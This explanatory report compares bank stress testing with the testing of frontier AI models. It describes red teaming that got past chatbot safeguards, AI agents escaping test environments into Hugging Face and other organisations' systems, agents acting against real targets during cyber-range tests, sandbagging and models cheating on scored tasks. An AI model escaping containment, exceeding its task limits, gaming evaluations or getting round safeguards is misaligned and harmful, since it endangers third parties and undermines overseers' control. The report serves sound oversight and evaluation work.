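# Stress testing frontier AI models when capabilities change quickly

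## What stress testing a frontier AI model means

A stress test checks whether a system, or an institution that depends on it, stays within a stated limit under severe but plausible conditions. Bank supervisors, for example, estimate whether a bank would have enough capital left after a hypothetical recession. In artificial intelligence, people use the term more loosely. It can mean giving a model a biology exam, trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, or running a rehearsal that involves no AI model. These tests examine different things, so a reassuring result from one often has no bearing on the others.

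### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Mythos was one in April 2026, when Anthropic, its American developer, first released it to roughly 50 organisations. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, it had a notable ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. A model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones appear, even if it has not changed. American policy also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model". An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 defines this as a model whose cyber capabilities meet a threshold that officials set through classified tests, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. A model that excelled at biology and was poor at hacking would be a frontier model in the ordinary sense but not a covered one.

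A model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task, to do much beyond answering questions. A model asked to repair a faulty program in a plain chat window can only propose a repair, but it will usually get further if a harness lets it run the program, read the error message and try again.

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out the most a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing power or extra training. A model that scores zero on a virology question because it refused may or may not know the answer. To find out, testers have to reword the question or obtain a version of the model that does not refuse. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists refusals among the things that can distort a score, along with "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately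 underperforms. Poor elicitation is dangerous because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusals, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. For example, a provider might close a user's account after noticing that the user is asking about explosives. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers write these thresholds down in advance, in what they call safety frameworks. Some frameworks name the required safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the overall risk once the safeguards are in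 place.

### Four activities that share a name

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds, which require very different amounts of resources. The least demanding compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop there. Otherwise, testers may look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts believe a novice lacks and would need to cause a disaster, such as competence in a wet laboratory, and check whether the model can supply it. If no bottleneck remains, they may simulate the threat itself. For a biological attack, novices attempt a stand-in for the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates is an estimate of what the model adds. In practice,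 developers often run these evaluations in parallel or go back and forth between them. If a model crosses a threshold in such an evaluation, the developer has to respond with safeguards, but the result is a finding about the model, not a failure.

In red teaming, people play the attacker and try to get past those safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, covertly red teamed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four platforms triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less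 than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

That is good evidence that the safeguards could be beaten. It is much weaker evidence about how much danger the models added, since the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from. Only a comparison with people working without the model, as in a threat simulation, could show how much the models added. Red teaming is also better at showing that a vulnerability exists than at ruling one out, because a failed attempt shows only that those people did not find one in the hours they had.

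A stress test in the strict sense sets the limit and the scenario (the set of adverse conditions) beforehand, so that whatever is being tested can pass as well as fail. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 95 of every 100 attempts to extract weapons advice. A stress test would check whether the monitoring still meets that figure under worse conditions. For example, one of two classifiers might be out of action, and the model might have become more capable sooner than the existing tests and safeguards allowed for (a capability shock).

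Published guidance on language models seldom describes a full stress test. RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing*, an entry in a guide from the American research organisation, describes the closely related practice of resilience testing, which evaluates how well a system can withstand and recover from failures, crashes or unexpected disruptions. For a language model, the tester defines which actions the product allows, sorts each input as inside or outside that scope, judges the response, and scores how well the model kept to the scope under hostile prompts. RAND takes these steps from Galtea, a firm that evaluates AI systems. A stress test would also need a pass mark and a reason to think the prompts were severe enough.

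Finally, an exercise tests how an institution copes with an AI-driven shock. For example, the managers of a hospital network might learn that attackers have a model that finds flaws in the patient-records software faster than the supplier can fix them. The managers then have to work out what to switch off and who has the authority to do it. This doesn't require running an AI model. The exercise covers backups and chains of command, as well as capital if the institution is a bank.

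### What is under test

A stress test can target the model alone, the model together with its safeguards, the company that builds and runs it, or the institutions exposed to it. A good result for one of these usually does not carry over to the others.

If a capability evaluation finds that a model is too weak to help with a weapon, its safeguards hardly matter for that risk. Once the model is strong enough to help, they do matter, but the evaluation doesn't measure whether the model will reliably refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly leaves the effectiveness of new safeguards, and the monitoring of harm after release, outside the scope of its report. Seeing the safeguards work some of the time is also not enough. Each of the four platforms in the GAO study refused at least one dangerous request, so a tester who checked only whether they ever refused would have passed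 all four.

Stress testing the company is a separate task again. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent (a model that acts through tools with little supervision) used a previously unknown flaw in part of OpenAI's test environment to reach the open internet, then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation was very informative about hacking ability, and although it wasn't meant to test whether OpenAI could contain its own models, it showed that OpenAI had failed to do so. Anthropic then went through more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A misconfiguration, which no capability score would have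 revealed, had let the models online, and weak passwords or endpoints with no authentication let them into those systems.

Attention has since moved to the companies' internal controls. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor who checks these controls is testing the company and may never measure what the model can do.

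Exposed institutions cannot choose which AI model an attacker will use against them. A bank may face a model whose developer passed every test or ran none. The model may also be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot stop an attacker by suspending an account. A clean result for one company's model therefore does little to protect a power station, and a power station's success in rehearsals is not evidence about the model. Some public money may go towards testing institutions' defences. In November 2026, US Senate appropriators proposed setting aside $5 million or more to probe those of civilian agencies with the help of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

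The main difficulty in stress testing is that a result describes one model version in one set-up on one date. The developer may train the model further, so that the version in use is no longer the one tested. A better harness can let the same model do new things. Attackers may discover a trick that the red team had not thought of, so safeguards that held in March can fail in June even though neither they nor the model has changed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between the platforms. More trials would have fixed the statistical weakness but would not have kept the results from going out of date.

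### Who tests, and with what power

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the fullest access to their models and can hold one back because of what they find. But they are also evaluating their own work, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the teams that build a model and the teams that assess it. Private evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, work from outside the company, but they generally see only what a developer agrees to show them and cannot order developers to act. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that such organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

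Government testing institutes mostly have expertise without authority. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and no statute obliges a developer to hand one over. AISI is not a supervisor like those in banking, which examine firms continuously and can demand changes.

Its American counterpart was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains formally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of national security risks,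 with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*, 2026).

It is not entirely clear who directs the centre. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Critics quoted in the story fear that political pressure could alter or mute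 its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and standing.

The executive order of June 2026 gives a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. They may also decline, because the order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalised the detailed framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. According to MeriTalk, a bill that Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA access before release, and deployment would generally depend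 on carrying out the agency's recommendations.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, comes closest to being a supervisor. *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate these models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to them, including to their source code. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, online copies of both articles). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

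So far the Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. Whether the Act covers those incidents is disputed. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act in general exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore think the Act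 does not apply to the incidents, while a Commission official holds that it can apply when a model breaks out and affects the EU market. If the specialists are right, the strongest testing power in force anywhere does not cover the stage at which the July failures happened.

Bank supervisors examine banks year after year, and they can make a bank that does badly hold more capital or repair its controls. AI testing does not yet have such a routine, and bank supervisors have no say over how developers train or release models.

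## How bank supervisors run stress tests, and what carries over to AI

Every year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, tests the largest banks in the United States against a hypothetical recession to estimate how much capital each would have left at the worst point. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. Losses come out of it first, so a bank with plenty of capital can absorb many bad loans and still repay its depositors and keep lending.

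### From scenario to capital requirement

The Federal Reserve begins a stress test by writing a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock. The scenario is not a forecast, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says in a summary on Mondo Visione that stress tests do not predict how likely a scenario is.

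In the speech *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025), a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury during the first American stress test in 2009, explains why the Fed normally sets peak unemployment at 10% or more, however well the economy is doing. If unemployment starts at 4%, the scenario adds at least six points, but if it starts at 7%, three may be enough. This makes the test harshest in good times, when borrowers look safer than they are.

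Each bank then sends the Fed detailed data about its business, and the Fed uses models to estimate the losses the bank would suffer in the scenario. A mortgage model, for example, uses past downturns to estimate how many more borrowers will default when unemployment rises and house prices fall. Other models project the income the bank would still earn. The banks run the scenario through their own models too. In a 2026 paper for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, Til Schuermann observes that banks tend to be more optimistic than supervisors about their ability to withstand shocks. Banks reply that supervisors are too gloomy. He thinks the most plausible outcome should lie between the two.

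Next, the Fed divides the projected capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Under simple weights, a commercial loan might count twice as much as a home loan of the same size. The result is the capital ratio. The test uses the ratio's lowest point in the scenario, which may come well before the end.

Since 2020, the Fed's last step has been to convert the projected fall in the ratio into a "stress capital buffer", which a bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. The buffer equals the fall plus a year of planned dividends, and it cannot be less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

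Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. It plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends over the next year. The table shows its results under moderate and heavy losses. For simplicity, it leaves out taxes and the surcharges that apply to the largest banks, and holds risk-weighted assets constant.

| | Moderate losses | Heavy losses |
|---|---|---|
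| Starting capital | $12bn | $12bn |
| Income up to the worst quarter | +$3bn | +$3bn |
| Losses up to the worst quarter | −$8bn | −$12bn |
| Capital in the worst quarter | $7bn | $3bn |
| Lowest capital ratio | 7% | 3% |
| Ordinary minimum | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Fall in the ratio | 5 points | 9 points |
| Buffer (fall plus dividends) | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Capital the bank must hold now | 10% | 14% |

If the scenario produces moderate losses, the bank stays above the minimum throughout the recession. It must hold 10% today and has 12%, so it has $2 billion to spare. If the scenario produces heavy losses, the bank falls below the minimum. Its requirement rises to 14%, which leaves it $2 billion short. It must then rebuild its capital before it can pay shareholders freely again, even though the losses have occurred only in the scenario.

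All 32 banks stayed above the minimum capital ratio in the 2026 test. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected more than $708 billion in loan losses, but the banks' combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points because their continued income would offset some of the losses. The results did not affect capital requirements that year, for reasons related to the dispute over secrecy.

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) use judgement to decide how much a result should affect a bank's capital requirement, while the Fed applies a formula. The Fed's test covers about two years, the ECB's three and the Bank of England's five. A longer test can capture losses that emerge slowly, but projections become less reliable the further ahead they run.

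### Testing backwards, and testing the whole system

A reverse stress test starts from the damage and works back to possible causes. The ECB, for example, designed a test of geopolitical risk in which banks look for plausible scenarios that would lower their capital ratio by three percentage points. For the bank in the table, that means a loss of $3 billion. A war might close a shipping route and bankrupt several of its borrowers, or sanctions might freeze its assets abroad while a cyberattack stops it from taking payments.

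As the Systemic Risk Centre paper notes, this exercise makes people consider scenarios they would otherwise have missed, though it is less useful for deciding how much capital a bank needs. It can show that a loss is possible, but not how likely it is.

Tests of single banks also leave out how banks affect one another. One bank can raise cash in a crisis by selling bonds, but if twenty banks sell in the same week, the price falls and all twenty lose money, including those that would have survived on their own. A system-wide test tries to include such second-round effects. The Bank of England has run one that also covered other kinds of financial firm. The Fed's annual test doesn't model contagion between large banks, and Barr argues in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the test's other assumptions should be cautious to make up for that.

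### Why investors believed the 2009 test

By early 2009, investors no longer trusted the large American banks, whose mortgage losses outsiders could not estimate. The authorities gave the 19 most important banks the same test and published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result. Ten banks needed a total of $75 billion in additional capital and had six months to raise it. Nine raised it privately. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring against large banks' defaults returned to its level before the worst of the crisis.

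Publishing bad news about banks during a panic could easily have made the panic worse. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, the law professor Kathryn Judge explains why supervisors could take that risk. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Supervisors hesitate to run a public test that might reveal weakness if they have no way to limit the damage.

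Another explanation gives more weight to the Fed's independence. The Fed had its own expert staff and some protection from lobbying and political pressure, so investors had reason to think it wasn't just declaring the banks healthy. Europe's experience fits both explanations. Markets put little faith in the European tests of 2010 and 2011, which had neither a common fund that could recapitalise banks directly nor a central bank in charge. They took the ECB's tougher 2014 exercise more seriously. Because the early tests lacked both the money and the independent tester, their failures can't show which mattered more.

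It is unclear how much the 2009 stress test achieved by itself, because the government was also guaranteeing bank funding and the Fed was supporting markets in other ways. Barr reports that large American banks have raised their capital ratios from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the crisis. That is encouraging, though other reforms contributed to the increase.

### Tests that missed the danger

In July 2010 European supervisors tested 91 banks, and only seven failed. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the next round in July 2011, and by October governments were breaking it up. One weakness of the 2010 test was that it assumed losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amounts they intended to keep. A bank could therefore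 pass while owning a lot of the debt that investors feared most.

Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, failed in March 2023 before it had taken a supervisory stress test. The bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters blame the lack of a test on earlier rollbacks of the rules and long transition periods.

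A test might not have helped much anyway, because the Fed's severe scenarios have usually paired a recession with falling interest rates, which would have made the bank's bonds more valuable. Even in 2023, when inflation was high and central banks were raising rates, the Fed relied on one such scenario. Rates can't rise and fall at once, so testing for both risks takes at least two scenarios. Feldberg (2024), a Fed analyst during the 2009 test, urged Congress to have supervisors use several, and Schuermann suggests three to five. The Fed has since run additional exploratory scenarios that do not affect capital requirements.

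A stress test can miss a risk that its designers know about. The Fed had decades of data on interest rates and knew they could rise, yet a bank could have done well in the Fed's main scenario while being very exposed to the rate increases that were actually happening.

### The dispute over secrecy

For years the Fed told banks much about its stress test models but withheld some details. Bank trade associations sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. Their complaint has some merit, because a test result can stop a bank from paying dividends, and a bank that cannot see how the Fed reached that result will struggle to challenge an error or plan ahead.

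The Fed gave way in stages, first proposing in April 2025 to average each bank's results over two years to make requirements less volatile. In October it published its models and proposed inviting comments on the scenarios every year. The following February it froze capital buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took the comments into account. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said this would allow it to correct deficiencies in the models. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* adds that academics and risk managers might notice vulnerabilities that supervisors had overlooked.

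Barr voted against the changes. He worries mainly that banks will prepare for the test instead of for a recession. He cites short-term hedges that some banks bought in the late 2010s, which would pay out in a deep recession much like the Fed's scenario. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they would have become too expensive to renew as a real recession approached.

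If the bank in the table bought a hedge that paid $2 billion in the moderate scenario, its ratio would fall by three points instead of five. Its requirement would drop from 10% to 8%, and it could pay $2 billion to shareholders without making its loans any safer.

Banks gamed the stress tests while parts of the Fed's models were still secret, so secrecy doesn't prevent gaming, though it does make it harder. A bank with the full models could look for every asset whose risk the models underestimate. If many banks bought the same assets, one mistake in the Fed's models could become a problem for the whole banking system.

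Banks may also stop thinking for themselves. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, warned of a "model monoculture" in which banks copy the Fed's methods, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. The same article reports that in 2011 the head of the New York Fed compared giving overly detailed instructions to a parent solving a child's homework and never learning whether the child can do it alone.

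Public comment can also slow a test down and soften it. Banks have good reason to object when a model overstates their losses, but little reason to object when it understates them. As a warning, critics often cite the tests that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran on those two American mortgage companies. The law required the regulator to disclose its models and scenarios in full, and the tests relied on outdated assumptions. Both companies passed, but the government had to take control of them in 2008. Disclosure was probably not the only cause, but it made the tests harder to update.

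Barr saw the same thing starting when the Fed froze the banks' capital buffers. He dissented because he wanted to set new requirements from the 2026 results, which reflected the banks' latest risks (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

It is unclear how much weaker the tests will become. In his October 2025 dissent, Barr calculated that the new loss models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in earlier tests. The Fed replied that changes to its income model largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income projections would rely on estimates from the banks.

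The Fed nevertheless adopted the rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). The averaging begins in 2028. The Fed expects the reforms to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. But if the ratio of the bank in the table fell by three points in last year's test and five in this year's, the average fall would be four, and the bank would hold a point less capital than this year's result alone would require. Hill's *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (2026) reports that the trade associations dropped their lawsuit in December.

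Barr had proposed that the Fed separate the tests from capital requirements and raise the ordinary requirements to compensate. This would remove the legal case for publishing the models and let the Fed change its scenarios as often as it liked. However, the requirements would fit individual banks less well.

### What carries over to AI

Using the same scenario for every firm carries over to AI fairly easily. A supervisor could give every developer the same problem, such as a stolen password for the system that stores its unreleased models, and set the same limit on how long the developer may take to notice the theft. Schuermann points out that banks always know more than their supervisors about their own business, but supervisors can compare banks with one another. The same would be true in AI, provided every developer faced the same test. GAO could not rank the four chatbots from its red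 teaming, partly because they did not all face the same attack scenario.

Reverse tests may suit AI even better than they suit banks, because they don't require anyone to estimate how likely a failure is. A developer could start by assuming that one of its agents has reached the open internet, then list the combinations of weak passwords, software flaws and inattentive staff that would let it happen.

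Stress tests of AI models can also have binding consequences, if the law provides them. The Fed can restrict a bank's dividends after a bad result without the bank's customers noticing. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it is much less targeted. Withdrawing a model hurts everyone who relies on it, so officials may hesitate to do it unless the danger is obvious. A supervisor would also need smaller penalties, such as delaying one feature or capping the number of users.

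Once results have consequences, developers will probably ask to see the tests, as the banks did. The case for keeping at least the exact tasks secret is stronger for AI than for banking, because a developer can train a model on published questions until it answers those well but similar ones badly, while a bank has to rearrange its investments to exploit a published scenario. A supervisor could still publish its methods and results.

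It also matters who pays the tester. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are to hire their own external auditors, which creates a similar conflict of interest.

The loss model does not carry over. The Fed can estimate how many mortgages will default if unemployment reaches 10%, because it has seen people lose their jobs and stop paying before. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many hospitals attackers will shut down if a model becomes twice as good at finding software flaws. The number depends on how many attackers use the model, what they want and how quickly hospitals repair their systems. An AI test can still measure whether monitoring catches 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse, but not how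 much harm the other five will do, so there is no obvious way to decide whether 95 is good enough.

AI lacks the long record of crises that would help with stress testing. The escapes of July 2026 are useful for scenarios, but a handful of incidents with models that developers are already replacing is a poor basis for predicting the next one. Bank tests also struggle with cyberattacks and other risks that have little precedent, according to American Action Forum.

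The capital buffer is the hardest part of bank stress testing to replace in AI. Capital can cover losses from any source, so if the Fed worries about office loans and the losses come from credit cards, the same money covers them. Safeguards on AI models are much more specific. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't help when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. Spare staff, backups and a tested way to shut a model down cover a wider range of failures, and insurance could compensate some victims, but none of these can recover a model that people have already downloaded.

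Judge's point about public money also applies here. In 2009 the supervisors could announce that a bank was weak because they had public money to strengthen it. Someone who discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can ask the developer to hold the model back. But if the model is already on thousands of private computers, announcing the discovery may do little except help attackers find that ability.

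## How a stress test of a frontier model is designed

Much of a stress test's result depends on choices that testers make before they run the model. They choose the model version, the harness, the harm to test for, whether to leave safeguards on, the test conditions, and what counts as a failure. Two competent teams that choose differently can publish opposite findings about the same model, as OpenAI and AISI did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

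### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without affecting real systems. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's internal network. According to the news site SOURCE // NEWS, it has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without any passwords and has to reach a protected database.

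AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. A model has to link the steps, so one that is good at isolated hacking puzzles can still get stuck partway. The test network is easier to attack than a real one because the model already has access, the designers planted a route through the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

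AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack. This is a rough measure of the task's difficulty, and the model may take much more or less time. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. A model that finishes this range may still be unable to do other tasks that take an expert 20 hours, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time.

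In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version Anthropic saved later in training, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

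AISI concluded from the April results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but did not claim that the model could defeat well-defended ones.

### The version, the harness and the safeguards

Both sets of results are for "Mythos Preview", so anyone who quotes a result without naming the checkpoint can be wrong by a factor of two. In AISI's first test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That was close to the 3 completions by the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who took the similarity as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. The two models look less similar when the newer checkpoint is used. Testers should therefore record which version they ran,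 and the developer should say whether customers will get the same one.

AISI uses a simple harness for its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A simple harness is fine for measuring a trend, but a stress test should use a better one because a serious attacker would build one.

Testers also have to decide whether to switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, or leave them on to measure what an ordinary customer could get out of it. There are good reasons to switch them off, as AISI often does. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried, and AISI points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

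But a test with the safeguards off cannot show how dangerous the protected product is. Running the same scenario with and without safeguards would be better. If a model completed an attack in 60 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in 3 of 100 with them, the difference would show how much protection the safeguards provided, and how much the developer would lose if they stopped working.

### The harm and the conditions

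After concluding that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, OpenAI named two ways the model could cause severe harm. Malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised action by itself. These need different tests because a model's hacking skill doesn't determine how often it oversteps its limits. To test for misuse, testers tell the model to attack something and see how far it gets. To test for unauthorised action, they give it a legitimate task with clear limits and see whether it stays within them.

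Testers next set the conditions of the test. Computing power is the easiest condition to adjust, and testers measure it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. For the shorter tasks, AISI normally allows only 2.5 million. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth every time as well.

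The number of attempts can matter just as much. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. So April's result of 3 in 10 is alarming if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and less so if the first failure alerts the victim's security team.

Testers can also make the target harder, though even specialists find it difficult to set the right level of severity. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a newer range with stronger security and no planted attack route. With their safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2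 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

It is unclear whether Zero Energy was easier or harder to attack than a real company. It had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, and AISI had to turn off one Windows defence that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. However, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, thinks the network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

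Other hard targets have given different results. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again without planting any flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges but no success on the "Elite" ones. The claim that "Astra can break into hardened systems" is therefore too vague to be a useful test result.

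Giving agents tools makes a test more realistic but less safe. In one comparison of two ranges, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible cause. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access.

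One way to keep a stress test severe but plausible is to describe a particular attacker, such as a criminal gang with one skilled hacker and $10,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the gang could pay for nearly 60 runs, and a test that allowed only one attempt would be too mild. The test should also let the hacker help the model. AISI thinks human guidance could improve the Zero Energy results, but it did not measure by how much.

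### What counts as a failure

A model's success on a cyber range indicates a safety risk, so testers need to set a limit beforehand on how much success is acceptable. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range called The Last Ones, so it passes if the limit is a complete takeover of the network, but on average it fails if the limit is ten steps. The stricter limit makes sense if a human attacker could continue from where the model stopped and finish the attack.

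Testers also need to know why a model stopped. The April version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial ones, so its failure showed very little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Scoring rules can greatly change a stress test's result, even when the model's behavior is the same. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. From the same runs, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

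AISI published its results on The Last Ones without a pass mark, which makes the exercise a capability evaluation. A developer could turn it into a stress test by promising, for example, that with safeguards on and 100 million tokens per attempt, its model will complete the takeover less than 5% of the time.

### Who sees the scenario beforehand

Developers have to know something about a test, if only because testers may need them to switch off safeguards. Even if the exact tasks stay secret, a model can gain an advantage from practising on similar material. SpecterOps, the American security firm that helped AISI build its cyber ranges, offers dozens of ready-made ranges to other customers, according to its page *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Testers would want to know whether a model had trained on similar ranges.

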